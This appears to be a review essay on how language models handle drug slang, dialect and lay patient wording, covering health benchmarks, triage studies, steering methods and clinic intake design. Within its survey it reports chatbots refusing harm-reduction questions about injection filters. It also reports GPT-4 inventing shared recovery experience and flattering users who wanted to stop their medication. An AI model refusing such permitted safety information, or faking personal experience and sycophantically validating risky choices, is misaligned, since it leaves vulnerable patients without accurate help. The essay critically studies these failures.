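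Other tests of drug slang avoid most of the ambiguity. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multi-Class and Multi-Label Detection of Drug Use* (Ahmad, Batyrshin and Sidorov, 2025) reports 98% accuracy at identifying the drug in Reddit posts about overdoses. The labelling rules cover street names such as "smack" for heroin, "bars" for Xanax and "molly" for MDMA. However, the posts came from forums about drugs, alcohol and addiction, where "smack" is unlikely to mean a slap. When a post mentioned several drugs, the rules also favoured the one most directly linked to the overdose. A doctor would want to know about all of them, since the danger may come from the combination.

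### Drug use in hospital notes

Models also do well at finding drug use in medical records. Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, used discharge summaries from intensive care and emergency patients. Annotators marked the mentions of drug use in 1,151 summaries, and the models then classified individual sentences. These are some of the best F1 scores, the measure that combines precision and recall:

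| Category | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 1.000 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Cocaine | 0.994 | Llama-DrugDetector-70B |
| Heroin | 0.985 | o3-mini |
| Misuse of prescription opioids | 0.830 | Llama-DrugDetector-8B |
| All categories together | 0.917 | Llama-DrugDetector-70B |

The two DrugDetector models are versions of Llama that the team trained for this task. No single model achieved all these scores. Llama-3.3-70B scored perfectly on methamphetamine but only 0.655 on prescription opioid misuse, which is harder to detect because most mentions of these drugs in hospital notes describe ordinary treatment.

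The best overall model made errors that could create false patient records. In 126 cases, it inferred heroin use from a mention of injecting, although people inject other drugs too. In 103 cases, it inferred prescription opioid misuse without evidence. It also sometimes attributed a relative's drug use to the patient.

False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in everyday use, because about half the sentences in the team's dataset mentioned drug use, compared with 1.4% of the sentences in the full summaries. The models could still usefully supplement diagnosis codes, which hospitals often use to count patients who use drugs, since the codes identified only 59% of the patients whose notes documented drug use.

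None of this tests whether a model understands patients, because a clinician has already interpreted their words. If a patient says "I do a couple of blues a day" and the doctor writes "misuses oxycodone", the model doesn't have to work out what "blues" means. If the doctor didn't understand the phrase and left it out, as the physicians in the Appalachian study left out folk complaints, the model has nothing to find. The team also selected the summaries by searching for keywords, so the test missed any summary whose only clue was an unlisted street name. It had to drop fentanyl because the notes, which end in 2019, rarely mentioned it.

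### Asking a chatbot about drugs

Many people now ask chatbots about drugs. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) reports a survey of 995 Americans aged 18 to 29, of whom 32% had used AI for information about drugs or alcohol. Nearly all of these users wanted to know about risks or other consequences, and about half wanted details such as dosage. The sample came from an online panel, so the share among all young Americans may be lower.

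In *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 and LLaMA-2 75 verbatim questions from recovery forums on Reddit. The paper's paraphrased examples of these questions include "weed" and "fent" (fentanyl). Clinicians rated the answers highly, at 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 on average, but a counsellor who checked the facts found several dangerous ones. In one, LLaMA-2 treated a supply of unprescribed Xanax as "comfort medication". None of the dangerous answers quoted in the paper came from mistaking one drug for another.

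The team also had GPT-4 reword the background to one question 100 times. The question was whether someone could safely detox at home after abruptly stopping years of heavy heroin use. GPT-4 answered yes to 23 versions, which the researchers call extremely dangerous advice. They used a setting that makes the model's output quite random and didn't report how often the answer changed when the wording stayed the same. The advice was therefore unreliable, but the changes in wording may not have been the cause.

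Some chatbots refuse to answer questions about injecting drugs more safely. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 12 questions, mostly about the filters that people use to make injecting crushed tablets less risky. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 87% of the information on the study's checklist and ChatGPT-4o gave 77%. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 refused to explain how to use a filter and scored 22% and 18%. DeepSeek also advised against using any filter, which is worse than a refusal for someone who is going to inject anyway, because filters lower the risk of infection.

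Models that answer questions about drugs can still get them wrong. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions about drug safety. Most of the models answered nearly all the questions, but they often got fewer than 60% of those about doses and timings right. When asked about mixing opioids with ketamine, o4-mini described it as low risk under careful medical supervision. The reference source rates the combination as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. When the models could consult trusted sources, such severe underestimates disappeared, but milder ones became more common.

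Neither study shows what happens when a question contains slang. Wang and colleagues generated their questions with a model or a template, and used standard names in the questions about mixing drugs. Choo and colleagues wrote their own questions and acknowledge that real users may phrase theirs more colloquially. Researchers could test the effect of slang by asking a model the same question with "heroin" and with "smack". The model might refuse the slang version more often because slang suggests illegal use, or less often because its safety filter recognizes only the formal name.

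Content filters can also block text that uses a drug's street name in another sense. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, GPT-4's filter blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets, none of which the researcher had labelled as opioid-related. The team found that blocked tweets were mostly violent, sexual or otherwise objectionable. The same filter might block a patient's description of being smacked by a partner.

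NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) reports that Sam Nelson, 19, died of an overdose that his mother says ChatGPT had called safe. Her allegation is about dangerous advice, not a misunderstood street name. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* says ChatGPT mirrored Nelson's tone over many hours, and argues that sounding like a peer makes a chatbot more credible. Fluency in slang could therefore make wrong advice more dangerous, because users may trust a chatbot that talks the way they do.

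### From tracking a crisis to watching individuals

A model that can find opioid slang in millions of posts can also be used to identify the people who wrote them. Carpenter and colleagues support using such models only to monitor whole populations, as a guide for prevention and treatment. They strongly oppose using them to censor, profile or criminalize individuals. They released their code but not the tweets.

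They also argue that no text analysis can establish from someone's posts whether that person uses opioids, because posts may be untrue. Even a correct flag is weak evidence, since the tweets that counted as opioid-related included one promising to get illicit fentanyl off the streets, which reads like a politician's statement. If the police or an employer had relied on Gemini's flags for "smack", they would have investigated 72 tweets, only 27 of which the researcher could link to opioids.

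Private conversations with a chatbot could reveal much more than public posts. People often use chatbots because they seem anonymous. But de Vries and Schaub note that most chatbots send what users type to outside servers, and that users often don't know whether anyone stores or shares it. Many of these services also fall outside healthcare privacy rules. Someone who fears that a question about "blues" could reach an employer or a court may not ask it, even when the answer could prevent an overdose.

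## What evaluation datasets test, and what they leave out

The tests of drug slang mostly checked the labels models assigned rather than the advice they gave. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, covers 49 languages, but nobody seems to have counted how much dialect or slang it contains. The available tests of Nigerian Pidgin are very small, and a large trial with human users didn't compare varieties of English.

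### Four kinds of test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model understands patients who say "fell out" for "fainted". It could use any of four designs:

| Test | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model knows what to do about fainting | Whether it knows that "fell out" means fainted |
| Paired test | The answer changes when "fell out" replaces "fainted" | How often patients use the phrase, and whether they would act on the answer |
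| Real patient messages | How often the model is wrong about what patients send | Whether the phrase or something else caused the error |
| Trial with people | Whether people decide better with the model than without it | Which step went wrong, unless researchers also read the conversations |

Only the paired test isolates the effect of wording, and only if both versions contain the same facts. Most of the exam cases retold in patients' voices did not meet this condition because the retellings added clinical details. Real messages may differ in what people are asking about as well as in wording, so *Script Gap* also includes a translated set.

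### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It has 5,000 conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that a language model, not patients, wrote most of them from situations listed by doctors. Others came from doctors' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches.

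The tested model answers the last message in each conversation. Another model then checks the answer against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Criteria for desirable content carry positive points, and criteria for errors and safety risks carry negative ones. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the score for one conversation as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{maximum possible positive points}}$$

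The model's overall score is the average across conversations.

A patient might write that they have "sugar" (diabetes) and nearly "fell out" (fainted). A hypothetical scoring rubric might give 10 points for advising an immediate blood sugar check, 5 for asking about insulin, 3 for explaining other causes of fainting and 2 for plain language. A model that interprets "sugar" as sweets might earn only the last two, or 5 points out of 20. Its answer would be dangerous but would barely affect its average score. If 50 of the 5,000 conversations contained such phrases, and the model's score on those 50 fell from 75% to 25%, its overall score would drop by half a percentage point.

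### How much everyday speech does it contain?

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to classify the questions in six health benchmarks. They excluded about 1,300 HealthBench conversations with health professionals, leaving 3,692 with consumers. Of these, 81.5% were in English and 94% used lay rather than technical terms. The 682 conversations in other languages, if spread evenly over 48 languages, would give about 14 each, which is too few to compare regional varieties.

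Lay wording can be free of slang and dialect, as in "My stomach hurts." The audit had no category for dialect, slang or code-mixing, so it didn't measure how much of each HealthBench contains. It did find that some relevant subjects were rare, with only four questions mentioning substance use disorder and nine mentioning suicidal thoughts across HealthBench and two sets of fitness-tracker data. A high HealthBench score is therefore little evidence that a model would recognize "blues" as slang for oxycodone.

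Some HealthBench messages are informal, such as "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, Manvi S and colleagues, 2025) used this message and other HealthBench questions to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot that advises women in Mumbai on sexual and reproductive health. Myna Bolo interpreted "48" as 48 hours and explained when heavy bleeding needs a doctor. It lost points because the grading criterion was based on the assumption that the woman was 48 years old.

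A phrase like "high blood" can have two meanings, and a nurse would probably ask which one the patient intends. A test of dialect needs scoring criteria that give a model credit for asking too. Otherwise, the test will penalize a sensible response.

Dey and colleagues also found that many HealthBench questions and criteria sounded like health professionals rather than patients. This may not conflict with the 94% figure for lay wording, because Dey's team included the kind of professional questions that Rajkomar's team had removed, such as requests for diagnostic codes. Cultural assumptions caused other low scores. For example, Myna Bolo correctly said that Indian law doesn't prohibit breastfeeding in public, but lost points for not mentioning US law.

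### The successors to HealthBench

The newer versions mostly fill other gaps. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, uses conversations written by physicians about consultations, documentation and research, according to Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. It therefore tests how well a model understands doctors. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes mental health conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which should help with the shortage that Rajkomar's team found.

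Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of HealthBench's patient conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines. They then graded 18 models with both the adapted version and a plain machine translation. The models ranked in a similar order on both versions (Kendall's tau of 0.82, where 1 means the same order). But on the criteria the team had changed, the verdicts differed between versions 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same answers again.

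A benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly even if it scores many individual answers wrongly. Rankings could also hide a dialect problem, because the order would stay the same if every model lost five points when patients wrote in dialect.

Scores in different languages are also hard to compare. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 HealthBench items in six languages, and both scored lowest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.54 in Yoruba. However, GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and medical experts graded the rest. Stricter grading in English could account for the whole difference, so these scores aren't evidence that the model serves Yoruba speakers better.

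### Artificial and authentic dialect

A paired test needs two wordings of the same complaint, but a patient supplies only one, so most researchers use software or a language model to convert standard English text into dialect. The result can be something nobody would say, such as a question in artificial African American English that began "Hi docta, how might can".

Software that rewrites text in dialect using grammatical rules can produce "she done took her pills", but it can't supply anything it has no rule for, such as local names for illnesses. It may also use a dialect feature every time the grammar allows, whereas real speakers vary in how often they use it. A language model can add dialect vocabulary and spelling, but it may also add stereotypes. These faults could make a test too hard, because a caricature might confuse a model that would understand a real speaker, or too easy, because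 a model might find dialect written by another model unusually easy to understand.

Converting a finished case also leaves out the mistakes patients make, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the facts that matter. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) point out that patients describe sensations indirectly, run symptoms together, or stress an irrelevant worry and omit a critical detail.

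Authentic messages avoid these problems, but they have no matched standard version, and researchers can't control what patients send. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024) tested models on real questions to an Indian hospital's chatbot. The team couldn't control the mix of languages and received so few non-English questions that it warned against treating the non-English results as definitive. The spoken health dialogues in *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) do match across languages, but they are synthetic, and all of them draw on World Health Organization material that isn't tailored to local practice.

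A better compromise is to start with dialect text that a real speaker wrote and then produce a standard version of it, as Hofmann and colleagues did with tweets. Any artificial phrasing then ends up in the standard version, which models usually handle best, rather than in the dialect.

### Twenty cases in Nigerian Pidgin

About 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, or Naija, according to Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*. They wrote 20 patient descriptions, each in standard English, Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. Two models had to decide whether each patient had COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia or neither. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, and the other was NatLAS, a model developed for Nigerian languages. This is how many cases they got right:

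| Model | Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba-inflected English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| NatLAS | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Eleven of the patients had COVID-19, so a program that always answered "COVID-19" would have equaled NatLAS's score in Pidgin.

With so few cases, chance could explain much of the result. Llama changed its answer in three of the Pidgin cases, each time from right to wrong. If rewording were equally likely to help or hurt, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. NatLAS changed ten answers and ended up with six fewer correct, which is harder to attribute to chance but still not statistically significant by the usual threshold. These results are a good reason to run a larger test, but they don't show how often Pidgin speakers would get a wrong diagnosis.

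Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that NatLAS did badly because it had learned the formal Pidgin used by the BBC rather than the Pidgin people speak in clinics. They cite translation scores from another benchmark, in which models adapted to the BBC variety scored 76 to 83, while models scored about 54 on everyday Naija. The explanation is plausible, but these scores don't measure clinical accuracy. The metric, ChrF++, counts how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

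Suppose the reference translation is "She has no fever". The translation "She has fever" would score well because it differs by only one word, even though it reverses the meaning. A nurse would act correctly on "Her temperature is normal", but that translation would score badly. A model with a translation score of 54 could therefore make the right decision far more or far less than 54% of the time.

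### Noise is not dialect

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, created a dataset of noisy text by adding typos, swapping words for others that sound similar, or deleting words. In 151 of 270 results, the three models' performance fell by less than 5% or improved. The 270 results come from only 72 experiments, each scored on three or four measures, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. Deleting words reduced performance the most.

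These results are reassuring about typing mistakes, but the dataset doesn't test dialect. The texts were tweets, medical abstracts and questions about clinical notes, rather than patients' requests for advice. The sound-alike swaps include "deeda" for "did", which doesn't follow the grammar of any community. A model can also recover "diabetes" from "diabtes" because most of the letters are there, but spelling wouldn't help it recognize that a patient is using "sugar" to mean diabetes.

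### The Oxford trial

A model can interpret every word correctly and still fail if the patient leaves something out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. In one situation, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

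The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. These are the shares of cases in which a model named at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
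|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users, which works out to a little under half of cases. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

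Participants didn't tell the models enough, so the models named a relevant condition less often than they did when given the full scenario. When a model did name one, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant, so participants had to guess which to believe.

### What the transcripts showed

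Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or in reply to the model's questions, and the other nine never did.

The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model based its answer on a single term that wasn't central, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

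Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models did well on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where participants scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results didn't show which scenarios real people would find difficult. Tests that use simulated patients, such as *MedRoundsQA* and *SIM-UT*, may therefore miss problems that arise with real patients.

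These results aren't evidence about dialect, because all the participants spoke English and the researchers didn't compare varieties or styles of it. Participants also read about their symptoms in a text written by doctors, so somebody who says "fell out" at home could type "fainted" because the text used that word. Missing details and ignored suggestions could affect any speaker. Dialect might make the losses worse, but to measure that, researchers would need participants to describe symptoms in their own words.

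The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher benchmark scores alone would help, since these models already contained enough knowledge to do much better than their users.

### Did an exam format create the missed emergencies?

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts required the model to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that these instructions turned a conversation into an exam, so the result depends heavily on the format. Ramaswamy's team, by their account, considered the test conservative because real patients report fewer symptoms than a doctor's written case includes, which would make triage harder.

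Fraile Navarro's team tested five other models on 17 scenarios in both formats. With patient-style messages and no exam instructions, the models triaged 70.1% of cases correctly, compared with 63.6% under the exam format. The most striking result came from one asthma attack, which each model assessed 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times in free text:

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
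|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is strong evidence that forcing a model to answer with a letter can make it look dangerous when its free-text answer would have sent the patient to hospital. It doesn't show that the format caused most of the original errors. The letters alone can't explain what happened when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran 16 versions of each of two original emergency prompts. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, even with the letters. Claude Opus 4.6, which the letters hadn't affected in the team's own asthma case, chose it in only 7 of 16 asthma prompts and 9 of 16 prompts for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

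The free-text scores may also be too high, because two language models had to fit each answer into one category, even if its advice was conditional.

The replication has other limits. The team couldn't access ChatGPT Health from their location, so they tested general models, and language models wrote the scenarios. Even without the exam format, three in ten answers were wrong. The original study tested ChatGPT Health itself, but only over three days in January 2026. OpenAI didn't launch the service to US users until July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and may have changed it between the tests and the launch.

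The 51.6% figure is best read as a measure of how the product answered those particular prompts. It is a poor estimate of how often the product would send home patients with emergencies, but the replication doesn't show that the product is safe either.

The dispute also offers a little evidence about everyday wording. Under the exam format, the models got the asthma case right in 12 of 25 trials when the patient gave a full account in lay language. Judging by the published totals, they got it right in all 25 when the patient sent a much shorter message. This is only one case, but it suggests that a vaguer message doesn't always lead to less cautious advice. Across all 17 scenarios, the differences between wordings were small enough to be due to chance.

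### What an adequate test would need

Each existing study has only some of the features needed to settle whether dialect leads to unsafe advice. Khullar and colleagues used authentic messages but had no matched versions of them. Xia kept the facts the same but rewrote the cases instead of collecting patients' own words. The latest MIT study compared models with physicians but didn't test dialect. A test that could settle the question would combine authentic messages, matched versions with the same facts, and a comparison with physicians.

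A better test dataset would start with people who use the dialect every day, describing in their own words illnesses they have had. It would need several speakers of different ages, because one person's speech can't represent a community. Another speaker would then write a standard English version of each message, and clinicians who understand both would check that the two contain the same facts, especially about timing and negation. A third version in casual standard English would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. The model should answer each version several times, since its advice can change even when the message doesn't.

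The scoring should reflect how much harm an error could do. Suppose two models each assess 100 messages, 10 of them emergencies, and clinicians decide that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm:

| Model | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 92% | 3 × 10 + 5 = 35 |
| B | 1 | 15 | 84% | 1 × 10 + 15 = 25 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is safer by this measure. The factor of ten is only an illustration. Clinicians and patients should agree on the real weights before anyone sees the results. Weighting could matter in practice, because in a study cited by Hisada and colleagues, models most often failed the criteria that clinicians had weighted most heavily.

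Researchers should report results separately for each variety, with enough emergencies in each to be informative. If a model catches all of 60 emergencies described in Nigerian Pidgin, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 emergencies with no misses. An average over all speakers would need fewer emergencies in total, but it could hide a group whose emergencies the model often misses.

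Finally, nurses or doctors, only some of whom speak the variety, should triage the same messages under the same instructions, including permission to ask a question. If both groups understand a phrase that the model misreads, the fault is probably the model's. If only the clinicians who speak the variety understand it, patients may already have the same problem with human staff, and a model that prompts them to clarify could be an improvement.

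## Reducing errors without treating a patient's speech as a fault

A hospital whose model misreads patients can reword what patients say before the model processes it, change the model, have the model check its interpretation with the patient, or change how the record presents what the patient said. Rewording has the most direct medical evidence behind it, but it treats the patient's way of speaking as the problem.

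### Converting the patient's words

Accuracy improved in studies that rewrote patients' accounts in clinical prose, converted romanized messages to native script or corrected transcripts with a language model. These methods mainly fix errors in capturing or reading the patient's words, and they help little when the model already had the meaning right. Each conversion can also lose information, such as the habitual "be" in "my chest be hurting".

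A clinic could have the model assess both the original message and the converted one, and send the case to a nurse if the two labels differ. This would catch some bad conversions but give the nurse more work.

Asking patients to write in standard English is the easiest form of conversion, but it moves the work onto them. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which speakers of African American English (AAE) changed how they talked so that software would understand them, and found this frustrating and alienating. Older Black adults who expected trouble with voice assistants were more reluctant to use them to look for health information. A clinic that insists on standard English might therefore misread fewer messages partly because some patients stop writing.

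### Steering the model from inside

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests a remedy that does not change the user's words. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into standard English, and kept the 17,479 that it translated successfully. They then gave six open models the beginning of a tweet and measured which ending each model rated as more likely. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room", although only the second matches the way the writer talks.

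On average, all six models favoured standard endings, even when the sentence began in African American English (AAE). The preference was strongest for sentences with features such as multiple negatives ("ain't nobody") and weaker for those with habitual "be". Patients often use multiple negatives to say they don't have a symptom, as in "I ain't had no chest pain", so software that drafts or edits their messages might often rewrite such sentences. However, the study measured which wording the models favoured, and a model can favour standard English while still interpreting AAE correctly.

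In a second test, which is closer to a medical decision, the models labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, between 13% and 48% of tweets got a different label when translated into standard English, even though the researchers counted only tweets that got their original label again when translated back into African American English (AAE).

To reduce the preference, the team used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. The method has three steps:

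1. Run 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard beginnings through the model. At each layer, subtract the standard activations from the AAE ones and average the differences. The result is a direction that points from standard English towards AAE.
2. Find the layers that matter most. The team scrambled the AAE words with random noise, restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and kept the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE endings.
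3. Whenever the model runs, push the activations at those four layers a little way along the direction.

The push at layer *l* is

$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, \hat{v}_l$$

where *h* is the layer's activations, *v̂* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, *w* is the layer's share of the push, and *β* sets the overall strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and *β* times *w* was 0.5. The steered activations would be 2.3 and 1.4. Nobody has to retrain the model, and setting *β* to zero switches the steering off.

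These are the results on 2,000 pairs that the team had held back for testing:

| Model | AAE ending chosen after AAE beginning, before | After steering | Same sentiment label in both varieties, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 74% | 86% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 73% | 77% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 50.1% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 66.2% | 55% | 63% |
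| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 51% | 65% |

A light form of retraining raised the share of AAE endings by 6 to 12 points, less than steering did. Telling the models to treat the two varieties as equivalent raised it by only 2 to 6 points. Similarly, telling models to ignore a patient's voice had barely helped with the exam cases.

The size of the gain in the first two columns is hard to interpret. When the team cut the tweets at a different point, Phi-4's share of AAE endings rose from 40.1% to 60.1% without any steering, because a badly joined sentence affects a model's output for reasons unrelated to dialect. The comparison before and after steering is still fair, since both used the same cuts. But the researchers put more weight on a measure based on the probabilities of the endings, which showed the preference for standard English falling by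 a more modest 7% to 21%.

With steering on, the models handled standard English about as well as before, except that Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting it. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The steering was on for both standard English and AAE, so a clinic could in principle leave it on for everyone without first working out who speaks AAE.

This test used tweets rather than clinical text, none of its tasks involved a symptom, and it measured whether the labels agreed, not whether they were right. A model that called a heart attack non-urgent in both varieties would count as fully consistent. To find out whether steering makes patients safer, researchers would have to apply it to matched complaints in AAE and standard English and count the missed emergencies in each. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so a hospital that rents a closed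 model would depend on the vendor to do it.

### Asking, and reading the meaning back

A model can also ask about an uncertain phrase, or restate what it inferred so that the patient can correct it. This helps with capture and reading errors, because the patient knows what they meant, but does little about decision errors or speaker bias. For example, a patient could confirm the restatement "you have diabetes and almost fainted this morning", and the model could still tell them to rest at home.

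A model may need to ask a patient questions even when it understands their slang. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer 17,341 old posts from five Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use. Three experts in substance use research then examined a sample of 50 posts and replies for problems. One poster was considering tapering off "subs" (Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction). GPT-4 recognized the slang, but told the poster to cut the dose to 2 mg for a week and then to 1 mg. The experts objected that it had guessed at the person's current use and treatment history instead of asking, an error that a glossary of drug slang wouldn't have prevented.

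The experts also found replies that agreed too readily. When someone wanted to stop taking their medication, GPT-4 called the feeling "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. The experts said a human supporter should gently ask why the person wants to stop. A read-back has the same problem if it endorses what the patient said instead of just repeating it. A model can say "You want to stop taking Suboxone" so that the patient can correct a misreading, but saying "You're right to want to stop" is giving advice.

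The Oxford trial offers some indirect support, since participants often left out information the model needed and some never supplied it. But the trial compared different models with ordinary searching, so it doesn't show how much asking more questions would help. A trial of read-back itself would randomly assign patients to a chatbot with or without it, then count the misreadings patients corrected, the emergencies missed, and the people who gave up before answering.

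People giving up is a real cost, so a model shouldn't query every unfamiliar word. A question is worth asking when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the likeliest meaning is wrong, *L* is the harm of acting on it, and *c* is the cost of the delay and effort. Suppose one in ten patients who write "high blood" mean blood sugar rather than blood pressure, and acting on the wrong meaning is 50 times as costly as a question. Then *p* × *L* is 5, against a cost of 1, and the model should ask. If both meanings lead to the same advice, *L* is zero and the question only wastes the patient's time.

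The same rule should apply to standard English, which can be just as vague. "I'm dizzy" can mean that the room is spinning or that the speaker is about to faint. If only dialect prompts a clarifying question, dialect speakers have to do more work than other patients to get the same advice.

The wording of the question matters too. "Do you mean your blood pressure or your blood sugar?" is easy to answer and doesn't blame the patient. "Please rephrase your message" suggests that the patient wrote it badly, and a patient who didn't follow the summary may say yes to "Is that right?" just to be polite.

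### One message, handled without correcting it

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "My high blood acting up. I done took my pill and I feel like I'm fixing to fall out." The message is invented, but the Appalachian word list gives both high blood pressure and high blood sugar as meanings of "high blood". An intake program could record it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient's words | My high blood acting up. I done took my pill and I feel like I'm fixing to fall out. |
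| Interpretation (by software, not confirmed) | Feels about to faint. Has already taken a pill. |
| Uncertain | "High blood": blood pressure or blood sugar? Which pill, and when? |
| Question sent | When you say high blood, do you mean your blood pressure or your blood sugar? Which pill did you take, and what time? |
| Urgency | Nurse to call now, without waiting for the reply |

The message is urgent whatever the uncertain term means, since someone who is about to faint needs a call. The meaning does affect what the nurse does next, because a blood pressure pill and a diabetes pill can each make a person faint, for different reasons. When the patient replies, the program adds the answer as "confirmed by patient" and leaves the original message unchanged. If the interpretation is wrong, the next reader can see where the mistake came from.

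This takes up some screen space and a little of the nurse's time. It also protects against a model that adds details the patient didn't give, because the model can't change "has already taken a pill" to "took her blood pressure medication this morning" unnoticed.

### When a model talks like the patient

A model can understand a patient's slang, such as "subs", without using it in its reply. In Mittal and colleagues' study, a second language model judged that about 80% of GPT-4's replies used the forums' vocabulary, including "clean", "addicts" and "user", which the US National Institute on Drug Abuse considers stigmatizing. Forum members sometimes joke that they are "high-functioning addicts". The experts accepted such language among people with shared experience but thought it could stigmatize when a model produced it.

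About 30% of GPT-4's replies also included made-up shared experience, such as "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself". Another reply described starting on a 2 mg dose, called that a bit high, and advised the reader to try less. A reader could easily mistake this for a fellow patient's experience and act on it. Nobody seeking help received these replies, and the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rate may be different for current models.

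Whether people want a model to use their dialect depends on the setting. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven nonmedical situations, including personal assistants, customer service, email and text messages. More of them wanted standard English or a switch they could control than wanted a model to detect their dialect and adapt. They were more accepting of automatic adaptation in text messages and preferred standard English for email.

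The team also had 228 Black Americans rate text in AAE written by people and by models. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), this is how far they agreed that continuations of tweets sounded like someone mocking Black speech:

| Writer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 |
| Mixtral | −0.20 |
| Llama 3 | +0.14 |

Only Llama 3 differed reliably from the human writers. When the models continued interviews instead of tweets, raters on average disagreed that any of them sounded mocking. But one Mixtral text, full of spellings such as "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", received the highest possible rating for mockery.

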